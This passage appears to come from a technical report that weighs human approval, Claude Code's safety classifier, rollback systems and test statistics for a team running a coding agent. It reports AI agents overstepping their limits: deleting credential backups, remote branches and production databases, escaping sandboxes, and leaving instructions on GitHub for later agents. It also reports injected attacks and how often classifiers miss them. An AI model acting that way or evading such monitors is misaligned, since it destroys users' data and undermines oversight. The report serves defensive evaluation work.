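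Testers who saw the dangerous prompt early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This is evidence of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to prompts the more of them they see. However, each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the comparison is between different people, and those who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue also can't fully explain the low refusal rates, since the rate was only 17% even early in a session.

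The study is also limited because Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in an announcement promoting it. The project was artificial, and the testers had no code or data of their own to lose. Developers responsible for a production database might read more carefully, though a deadline could prevent that. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands the testers saw. If there were only a few, many of the 937 blocks would be repeats and provide less evidence about the classifier. The number of safe commands that either side refused in the study is also missing, which matters because an approver that refused everything would have scored 100%.

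In everyday work, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. This fits the idea that people approve by habit but doesn't prove it, because careful readers would also approve nearly all the requests if nearly all were harmless. Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they do read some requests. But people can reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of care.

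### Ting Yan's experiment with everyday tasks

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026). Ting Yan asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

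Each participant worked under one of three arrangements. One group decided on every action. In another, a model reviewed the actions and passed some of them to the participant. A third group first set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Arrangement | Participants | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% |
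| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The rules had little effect because 114 of the 140 were "ask" and only 16 were "never". Participants then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For access to private information, "never" would have blocked every overreaching action without blocking any necessary ones, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

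It is unclear why this group approved more than the others. Its members saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had marked "ask", so they may have judged a different mix of cases. Yan also added participants to this group alone after the initial random assignment. The gap was similar in the original sample, but that sample had only 16 people with standing rules. Participants felt equally in control under all three arrangements, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference in protection.

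### Why people did so much worse in Anthropic's study

In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did, whereas automated review did no better than people in Yan's. But Yan's automated reviewer could not block an action, only allow it or refer it to the participant. It referred all seven overreaching actions, and the participants then approved 46% of them. The 53.9% in the table therefore measures people's decisions after a model had picked out the right cases.

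If the reviewer had been able to block actions, the result would have been more like Anthropic's. It would have stopped the ten actions it passed on, which were all seven overreaching actions and three necessary ones, including an airport ride booking the user had asked for. These are one model's decisions on 18 scripted actions, so they are weak evidence of its accuracy elsewhere. But they show that readers cannot interpret a result for "automated review" without knowing what happens to an action the reviewer objects to.

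This still leaves a large difference between the people in the two studies, who blocked about 60% of overreaching actions in one and 14% of dangerous commands in the other. Several differences in design probably contributed:

- Yan's participants had supervision as their only job, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get through a coding task that the prompts interrupted.
- Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the price. A shell command takes some knowledge and effort to interpret.
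- Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreaching, so participants had reason to expect them. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous prompt in a session that could run to more than 50.
- Before starting, Yan's participants answered questions about whether an assistant should do such things without asking, which may have put them on their guard.

Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't say which matters most. The two studies also counted different things as failures. Of the 34 people who had to allow or refuse every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The user hadn't asked for the call, but few people would consider it dangerous.

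Neither study tested experts reviewing a few important actions with enough time to understand them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is consistent with the 13.6% figure only if those reviews are much more careful than the testers' were.

### How often the classifier misses dangerous actions

The classifier's false-negative rate varies enormously with the test.

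| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Anthropic: the commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Apollo Research: synthetic attacks, after Anthropic's changes | 7% |
| AmPermBench: ambiguous tasks, actions the classifier reviewed | 70.3% |
| AmPermBench: ambiguous tasks, all actions | 81.0% |

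Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from real sessions in which an agent was trying to help. It amounts to about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. For instance, a user's request to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of changes to the code) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the repository's history. Anthropic tried revising the classifier's instructions to correct this, but found no revision whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. These errors matter for the team because developers often give short instructions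 and leave the details to the agent.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier against deliberate attacks. In a two-week pilot, it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested again, using a second set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Over the two sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

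That figure includes attacks Anthropic had already studied, so the held-out set is the better guide to new ones. On that set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on this set had also started at 12%, it would have fallen to nearly 8%. The improvement seems real, but Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on ordinary work, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the classifier on.

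### Tests by outsiders

Independent researchers got much worse results on tasks that leave the user's permission unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for work on servers and other infrastructure. Each request has a clear goal but leaves open which target the agent may touch, how far the effects may reach or how much risk is acceptable. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared every decision with their own labels of what the user had authorised.

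The system missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far (95% interval, 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier does not review. The miss rate reached 92.9% on tasks that involved cleaning up old files and records, because agents often edited a state file when the usual command was unavailable. Anthropic justifies skipping these edits on the grounds that developers can review them through version control. That works for source code, but not if an edited file controls a live system before anybody looks at it.

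The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did review. It missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the user's permission and blocked the other 29.7%. It also blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Because these two block rates are so close, a block on these tasks was almost no evidence of whether the user had authorised the action.

Ji and colleagues' benchmark consists entirely of ambiguous cases, unlike ordinary work, so they do not claim to have refuted Anthropic's 17%. Some of the errors may reflect reasonable disagreement about what an unclear request permits. The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more context and a newer default model. The result is still a good reason for the team to find out how many of its own requests are ambiguous.

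A person or model that approves commands from their text alone can misjudge what a command will do, just as a denylist can. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a build command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because its effect depends on a file in the project. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what it does, and gives a model a short report of the effects. The model then decides whether to keep or discard the result.

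With Caper, 6.7% of 682 tasks from an existing benchmark ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six other systems. On 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command called a harmful tool, the rate was 7.8% with Caper and 35.3% to 94.1% with the others. Each of these 102 tasks had a safe twin that used the same request and command, and Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of the twins. Approvers that relied on text tended to block both the dangerous command and its safe twin.

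One of the six systems was Claude Code's automatic approval mode, but it ran with an OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model as the agent. Its results therefore describe Anthropic's rules and procedure, not the product that customers use. Wu, Chen and colleagues also developed both Caper and one of the two benchmarks, and they ran each task only once. The weakness they describe is plausible whatever the exact rates are, and it applies directly to package installation scripts in the team's container.

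Anthropic has not released the source of Claude Code's classifier, so *Ajar* (2026) had to measure it inside Claude Code. The agent never proposed some of the test actions, so the classifier's score covers fewer cases than the other defences' scores. In a preliminary check, the classifier allowed every action when the instruction appeared in the user's own message. That is consistent with its reliance on the user's intent, which also limited Anthropic's defences in the exercise with the malicious prompt.

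### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions, which avoids the artificial setting of the tester study. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database, and that the user had not explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

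These are shares of flagged sessions only, and Anthropic does not publish how often the monitoring flagged sessions in either mode. If it flagged sessions with the classifier more than about 2.6 times as often as sessions with manual approval, serious harm would have been more common with the classifier overall. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The comparison is consistent with the classifier preventing harm but can't show that it did.

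### What people want to know before they approve

If people approve badly when a prompt shows only a command, a better prompt might help. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and the tester study suggests that people may pay less attention than they report.

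Their answers show what an approval prompt should make obvious. About three quarters look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. They are more willing to approve if the access has clear limits, and two thirds are less willing if the action doesn't fit the task. In the interviews, people also wanted to know whether they could reverse an action. A command's text rarely provides this information, although the agent program could often identify at least which files the command names.

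In the survey, 57.9% of practitioners also asked for a lasting record or audit log so they could check afterwards what happened, and 56.1% asked for finer control over what the agent can use. But 42.1% sometimes skip the agent's reasoning because they are tired, short of time or overwhelmed by the amount, so more information isn't always better.

Refusals can also be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests, then watched the agent continue with a different approach and could not tell whether it respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach.

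Some researchers hope to spare people these decisions by predicting them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, collected decisions about sharing personal data from 205 people and built a model that predicted them with 85.1% accuracy. That figure measures how often the model matched users' decisions, not whether those decisions were safe, and the participants often granted too much or too little. A system that learns from approvals people gave out of fatigue will repeat those approvals, which is why Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference.

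Users also need to know whether a person or a model is making the decision. *How Agents Ask for Permission* examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that the Claude chatbot sometimes approved actions itself under a setting called "Needs approval". For example, it created an email draft without asking. Codex had an explicit switch for automated review, but the switch applied to every tool in the session. A team that reports "a person approves sensitive actions" should check the log to see whether a person approved them.

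### Measuring approval in the team's own setup

The evidence supports the team's choice to use a classifier instead of asking people to approve every routine command, but it doesn't support relying on the classifier alone for actions that could do serious damage. For a few such actions, the team can add ask rules and write prompts that state what will change, why, and whether anyone can restore it. Frequent prompts would probably weaken this check, but keeping them rare doesn't guarantee that people will reject a dangerous command, since even the testers who saw one early usually approved it.

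An ask rule also needs a person to answer it. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, it denies actions that still need approval, so an unattended job may stop halfway. Denial is usually the right outcome for a dangerous action, but the team should know before scheduling the job that it may not finish.

The team can measure its own approvers by building a set of dangerous actions and a matching set of safe ones from its own work, including the kinds of vague requests its developers make. It should run both sets in a copy of the container with harmless data and report the error rate for each set separately. It should also count edits inside the project separately, because the classifier doesn't check them. If people also approve actions, the team can slip a harmless imitation of a dangerous request into their normal work, with their general consent, and record how many prompts they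 had already answered that day.

The test report should name the classifier's model as well as the version of Claude Code. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026 and now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default. A recent version of Claude Code also lets users choose another model. Some sessions instead send actions to Anthropic's servers for review, so two sessions with the same settings file can have different approvers.

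## Handling actions that are permitted but were not requested

Most of the classifier misses that Anthropic examined came from reading too much permission into a user's request. A permission covers a kind of action, such as deleting branches, for as long as it lasts, while a request covers particular things at a particular moment and often doesn't name them.

Suppose a developer asks the team's agent to clean up old branches, and it starts deleting remote ones, as the agent in Anthropic's incident log did. The repository host accepts the token, no deny rule matches, and the container stays intact. Every control that checks permissions has worked as designed, yet a colleague's unmerged work may be gone. In another case from the log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

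Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. No approver could apply that rule literally. Developers rarely specify every step of a task, so someone has to judge which unstated steps a request covers.

### A benchmark of overeager actions

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count an action as overeager if the prompt did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changed something or read a file marked as sensitive. In one of their scenarios, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and a backup with the only copy of some production credentials. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Three of the four products they tested deleted the backup.

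Each of the 500 scenarios contains traps, which are conditions that a program checks in the record of the run, such as whether the backup still exists. A run counts as overeager if it triggers at least one trap. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and the open-source agent OpenHands with six models, for a total of 15 agent-model combinations and about 7,500 runs. They turned off approval prompts, so the rates measure what agents attempt, not what would get past a classifier.

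Two people also labelled a sample of 50 runs. They confirmed 19 of the 25 runs the program had flagged and found none it had missed, so the published rates are probably somewhat too high.

### Why the rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1%

The result others quote comes from a pilot with 76 scenarios, not from the main benchmark. Each scenario had two prompts, identical except that one included a block stating what the user had authorised.

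| Model running in Claude Code | Overeager runs, scope stated | Overeager runs, scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The increase from 0.0% to 17.1% comes from 13 of 76 runs, with a model that Anthropic did not make. Rashidi says out-of-scope actions occur at rates "up to 17.1%", but the same pilot has a higher rate.

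Qu and colleagues think that an agent that reads a statement of scope stops inferring boundaries and just matches its actions against the text. On this view, a benchmark that states the scope tests reading rather than judgement.

A simpler explanation is that the agent lacked information. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) calls an instruction underspecified when it leaves the correct operation, object or scope unstated. An agent that keeps to a stated limit is doing what its user asked, but if no limit is stated, it has to guess what the limit is. Another possible explanation is that any paragraph about consent makes a model more careful in general.

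All three explanations predict the rise, so the pilot can't distinguish between them. A better test would state limits for some files and set traps on similar files that the statement doesn't mention. An agent that only matches text would leave the first group alone, while one that understood the user's concern would tend to leave both alone. A third prompt, with a general request to be careful, would show how much caution alone achieves.

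Results from the main benchmark cast doubt on the size of the effect. Qu and colleagues varied the statement of scope there along with four other features, such as prompt style and the number of distracting files. With GLM-4.6, Claude Code was overeager in 14.4% of runs without a statement of scope and 11.8% of runs with an explicit one. With MiniMax-M2.7, the rates were 13.2% and 10.1%. Differences this small could be due to chance.

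They attribute the drop to the extra variation. But varying other features evenly shrinks an average effect only if the effect is weak in many of the new scenarios. They acknowledge that the pilot probably gives an upper bound for a sensitive group. The pilot was also unstable, with one condition giving 21.1% in one round and 6.6% in another.

Agents were still overeager in roughly one run in ten when the scope was stated explicitly, which is hard to explain if they simply match declared text. Developers should still state the scope, since it takes only a sentence and may help, but the team can't report it as a control.

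### Comparing products

In the main benchmark, OpenHands was overeager in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three products with the same models. Qu and colleagues attribute the lower rates to OpenHands asking before it continues. But the settings they list turned off confirmation in OpenHands as well as in Claude Code and Codex, so confirmation prompts can't explain the difference.

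The 27.7% figure for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 is also doubtful. Qu and colleagues report that 8.8% of these runs triggered a critical trap, which would be 44 of 500 runs, but they count only 14 critical triggers. Fourteen would be 8.8% of about 160 runs.

A second benchmark from the same group reversed the ranking. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four products with five models and found overeager behaviour in 19.5% of 10,000 runs. OpenHands had the highest average, at 36.2%, while the others ranged from 11.2% to 16.1%. With Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands's rate was 1.1% in the first benchmark and 42.8% in the second.

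The new benchmark changed the method by adding small nudges to the prompts or files, spending more runs on scenarios that had already produced overeager behaviour, and counting any unrequested addition or removal of a file, even a change the user would have accepted. Qu and colleagues say that the results measure how often their method can elicit the behaviour, not how common it is. Because the rankings reversed, neither is a good reason to choose a product.

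### What 290 public reports show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports about agents misusing files, covering 13 agent programs from February 2024 to March 2026. Only 158 describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and the remaining 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated impact.

The agent program contributed to 218 reports, the model to 168 and the user's review to 105; some reports had more than one cause. In 50 reports, the category closest to overeagerness, the model understood the task but went too far, for example by deleting all of a project's code when the user had asked it to delete only the files it had created. In 76, the model pursued a different goal. In 28, the user's instructions dropped out of the model's context when the program shortened a long session, so the model may lose even a clearly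 stated scope before the work is finished.

Among the cases of harm or demonstrated attack where the outcome was known, 40% were unrecoverable and 31% were easy to reverse. In 68% of such cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. These percentages don't show how often agents cause damage, because they cover only what people chose to report, and people are more likely to write about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute.

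The reports also weaken the argument that edits inside a project need no approval because version control tracks them. Zhong and colleagues note that Git misses files outside the repository and files the user has set it to ignore, which often include secrets. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete.

### How staging, snapshots and rollback work

Zhong and colleagues propose that the file system should record what agents do and make it reversible. Their system, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the real files and works as follows:

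1. When a command opens a file to change it, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and applies the change to the copy. This is called staging. If the command deletes a file, YoloFS only marks it as absent.
2. The agent sees its changes as if they were real, while the original files stay as they were.
3. YoloFS writes each change to a journal, together with what was there before.
4. After each command, it takes a snapshot by adding a marker to the journal. If a later command changes a file that is already staged, YoloFS makes a new copy, so the earlier version survives.
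5. The agent receives a list of the files that the command changed. If something looks wrong, it can roll back to an earlier snapshot and try another way. The journal keeps the abandoned changes for the user to inspect.
6. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't commit its own work.

Secrets need different treatment because reading a file can't be undone. YoloFS therefore checks access rules before a read. If no rule decides whether to allow it, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user about that file. If the user doesn't answer in time, it denies the read.

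Caper, the approval system by Wu and colleagues, also relies on snapshots, but it withholds a command's output from the agent until a separate model decides whether to keep the result. YoloFS leaves that decision first to the agent and then to the user.

### Measured results

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and rolled it back in eight of the 11. The 95% interval for that success rate runs from about 43% to 90%.

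In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original folder, and the agent took this for normal deployment. The damage from an overeager action also looks like part of the job, so an agent's review of its own changes may be least reliable for these actions, which the team most needs it to catch.

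YoloFS kept those three sets of changes staged, so a user could still have rejected them, but the test did not measure whether users would. The projects had 10 to 41 lines of code. A real session can change hundreds of files, and users may give a long list of changes no more attention than a long series of prompts.

The drawbacks were small. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and needed the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. In a test that involved building the Linux kernel, YoloFS kept pace with an ordinary file system except for 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. Rashidi reports that another system, DeltaBox, saves and restores states within milliseconds by storing only the differences. Rashidi also reports a claimed 100% rollback rate for a third system in its own tests, but that figure is hard to interpret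 without the test conditions.

### What rollback cannot undo

A snapshot restores only what it covers. Wu and colleagues turn off outbound network access in Caper's container because a rollback can't reverse effects outside it. They suggest that package registries could be an exception, since downloads stay in the container and disappear with the rollback. That is too optimistic for the team's mirror, because a request can leave something behind there, as it did when OpenAI's agents used their mirror to exchange messages.

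Once an effect is outside, the best that anyone can do is to repair it:

- **Messages.** A correction doesn't remove the first message from the recipient's memory or inbox.
- **Disclosed data.** Cancelling a leaked credential stops further use, but not what somebody has already done with it. Leaked code stays leaked.
- **Payments.** A refund is a new transaction that the other party or the bank has to agree to.
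- **Other people's systems.** The owner may have to do the restoring and may first need to find out that something changed.

Backups help only if the agent can't reach them. Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which a Cursor agent erased the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with the backup stored on the same volume.

### Preventing or undoing in the team's setup

Undoing actions afterward works well when their effects stay inside the container, because the agent can work without interruption and a person can judge the actual result. The team should prevent actions whose effects leave the container, even if that occasionally blocks something useful.

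| Action | Choice | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Editing or deleting files in the working copy | Undo | A snapshot before each command, stored where the agent can't write, and a review before the work leaves the container |
| Installing a package | Undo the file changes, prevent outside contact | A snapshot, and a mirror with approved packages and no outbound connection |
| Reading a credential | Prevent | Credentials outside the container, added to requests by a proxy |
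| Pushing to a new branch | Allow, but prevent side effects | No builds with secrets until a person has reviewed the change |
| Deleting remote branches, rewriting history, pushing to the main branch | Prevent | Limits set at the repository host, plus a backup copy of the repository |
| Sending code or data to an outsider | Prevent | Egress limits, and a check of the account as well as the address |

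If the team later gives the agent a tool that sends email or spends money, a person should approve each use.

Claude Code's classifier has default rules against the actions in the fifth row. The list that Willison quotes includes force-pushing (overwriting a branch's history on the host), deleting remote branches and pushing directly to the default branch. But the classifier's decisions also depend on what the user seems to have wanted, so it might allow a deletion after a vague request to tidy up. A limit at the repository host doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the request. With a backup, the team could restore a deleted branch, although colleagues might lose time before anybody noticed.

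To measure how often the agent still takes permitted actions that nobody requested, the team can run its everyday test tasks with and without a stated scope, in a copy of the container connected to a dummy repository. The test report should give the rate of these actions under each condition, list the serious cases separately, and record which changes were undone by restoring the snapshot.

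## Turning test counts into a statement of risk

The tests recommended so far all produce counts, such as how many dangerous actions the classifier missed or in how many attempts the agent escaped its container. The security department wants to know how likely the agent is to do harm once it is at work. The mathematics connecting the two is short, but checking whether its assumptions hold takes more effort, and mistakes in that check matter more.

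### Nine misses in 52 actions

Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of the 52 real overeager actions, which corresponds to nine misses, the only whole number that gives 17% after rounding. The nine may itself be an average over several runs, since the first stage's 6.6% miss rate works out to 3.4 actions, which is not a whole number.

If the true miss rate were 12% or 25%, a sample of 52 could still easily contain nine misses. A 95% confidence interval contains the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the measured one. If many teams repeated the test and each calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval consists of every rate p for which

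|measured rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where n is the number of trials and the square root is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. For nine misses in 52, the interval runs from 9.4% to 29.7%. The classifier might miss one such action in 11 or nearly one in three.

The textbook formula is simpler because it uses the measured rate instead of p under the square root. Here it gives 7% to 28%, which is close enough. But if a test finds no misses, the square root is zero and the interval has no width, as if the test had proved the safeguard perfect. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true success rates. With 100 trials, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

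That average covers true rates from 0 to 100%. The formula does much worse near either end, and a good safeguard's miss rate should be near 0. If the true miss rate is 1%, about 37% of tests with 100 trials will find no misses, and the formula will then give an interval of 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred trials.

An interval doesn't correct for selection bias, and the 52 actions include only those that people noticed. A bigger sample doesn't help if it measures something else. Anthropic's 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out give a much narrower interval, 4.4% to 7.3%, but a team worried about overeager deletions learns more from the wider interval for the 52 actions.

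### When a test finds no failures

Suppose that none of the attacks in a test succeeds. If each attack has the same probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, then one attack fails with probability 1 − p, and all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the success rate were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one success. For more than about 30 trials, the bound is close to 3/n, known in medicine as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact formula for small trials of new treatments and warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because nobody in a small trial came to harm.

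The bound is one-sided, so it differs slightly from the upper end of a Wilson interval. For 15 clean runs, the formula gives 18% and the Wilson interval extends to 20%. The team can use either, as long as it states which one it used.

Carter and Woolson also use the formula to plan a trial. In their example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug lose some hearing. If seven patients receive the drug with a protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate is now below 31%. The team can plan its own tests in the same way:

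| Rate the team wants to rule out | Clean attempts needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

If one of n attempts succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a team that expects an occasional containment failure should plan for more attempts.

A test with no escapes also tells us only about the version tested. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), which introduced SandboxEscapeBench, reported that GPT-5 solved none of the tasks on the two hardest levels. With 25 attempts, the upper bound on GPT-5's success rate under those conditions is 11%. Claude Mythos Preview, released within months, succeeded in 16 of 25 attempts on the same tasks with a larger token budget.

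### The injection test with 720 attempts

In a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. This gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the attack success rate for each model, which looks very strong.

According to Anthropic, the 720 runs came from 72 scenarios that Trajectory Labs ran ten times each. An agent that ignores a planted instruction once is likely to ignore it the next time, so a repeat run adds less information than a new scenario would. If the repeats add no information, n is 72 and the bound rises to about 4%.

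Statisticians often adjust for repeats by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per scenario and ρ measures how similar the repeats are, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for identical ones. If ρ were 0.5, the 720 attempts would count as about 131 independent ones, and the bound would be roughly 2.3%. If every attempt fails, the results don't vary, so ρ can't be estimated from them. In that case, the usual correction for clustered trials also gives an interval of zero width, because it starts from the textbook formula.

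Repeating a test has some value because a model can respond differently to the same input. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small chat models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took its most predictable answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. The 74.0% figure is very sensitive to mistakes by the model that graded the answers. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. The overall pattern is still plausible, and it means ten repeats can easily miss a failure that would appear after a thousand.

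Angell and colleagues also propose a cheaper way to measure such rare failures. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this altered version, and weight each harmful answer by

probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model

The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original would give a harmful answer. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The team can't use this method because its model runs on a provider's servers and the team can't access the model's internals.

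The right bound for Trajectory Labs' result depends on what the team wants to predict. If it is how the agent would handle the same 72 scenarios again, the repeated runs are very informative. If it is how the agent would handle a scenario nobody has written yet, the number of scenarios matters more, and the 4% bound is safer to report. Even the 4% bound relies on future scenarios resembling these 72.

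Two other features of the test limit what it shows about the classifier. Trajectory Labs used attacks tuned on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not among the three, so none of the three faced an attack designed for it. The attacks also rarely succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the classifier, with an average success rate of 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models with 720 attempts each, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts, compared with none in 2,160 with the classifier on. If the classifier had no effect, both successes would still fall in the group without it a quarter of the time.

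The same test was more informative about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts when Codex ran with full access and in 42 of 720 when its automatic reviewer was on, a reduction of about two thirds. (These counts are calculated from the published rates of 19.03% and 5.83%.) OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer. A test can measure how much a safeguard helps only if a fair number of attacks succeed without it. To measure this for Claude Code's classifier, somebody would have to tune attacks on the current model until they worked, then repeat them with the classifier on.

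### Choosing the denominator

A rate also depends on what the tester divides by. The evaluation incidents of 2026 give wildly different rates, and all of them are arithmetically correct:

| Runs with unauthorised activity | Runs counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, all seven models: 10 | 122 | 1 in 12 |
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5: 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 | 35 | 1 in 35 |
| AISI, the other five models: 0 | 44 | None seen |
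| Anthropic, first review: 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, wider search: 7 | About 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

AISI's overall rate is about 1,900 times the rate from Anthropic's first review, but this does not show that Anthropic's tests were 1,900 times safer. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access in all its runs. Anthropic counted 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have obtained access, probably including many in which the model had none. Runs without access could not have produced an incident, so counting them lowers the rate without making anybody safer. The last row is even less useful as a risk estimate, because Anthropic deliberately reviewed a broad set of runs, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity.

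The count also depends on how the runs are checked. AISI reviewed all its runs using automated scans and experts who read transcripts, whereas Anthropic's first review relied on an AI-driven search that missed the seventh run. When a study has found no harm, the medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Both questions are just as useful here.

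AISI's runs weren't independent either. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. If the runs had been independent, the 95% interval for Mythos 5 would be 11% to 35%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, and the nine runs may reflect only a few separate decisions to break the rules.

Public incident reports have no usable denominator. Drug regulators face the same problem when doctors report side effects voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using such reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs. For an effect that never appeared in the clinical trials, the guidance instead recommends the rule of three, which can make the effect look more common than it is. The same caution against estimating frequency applies to the 290 public reports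 about agents misusing files.

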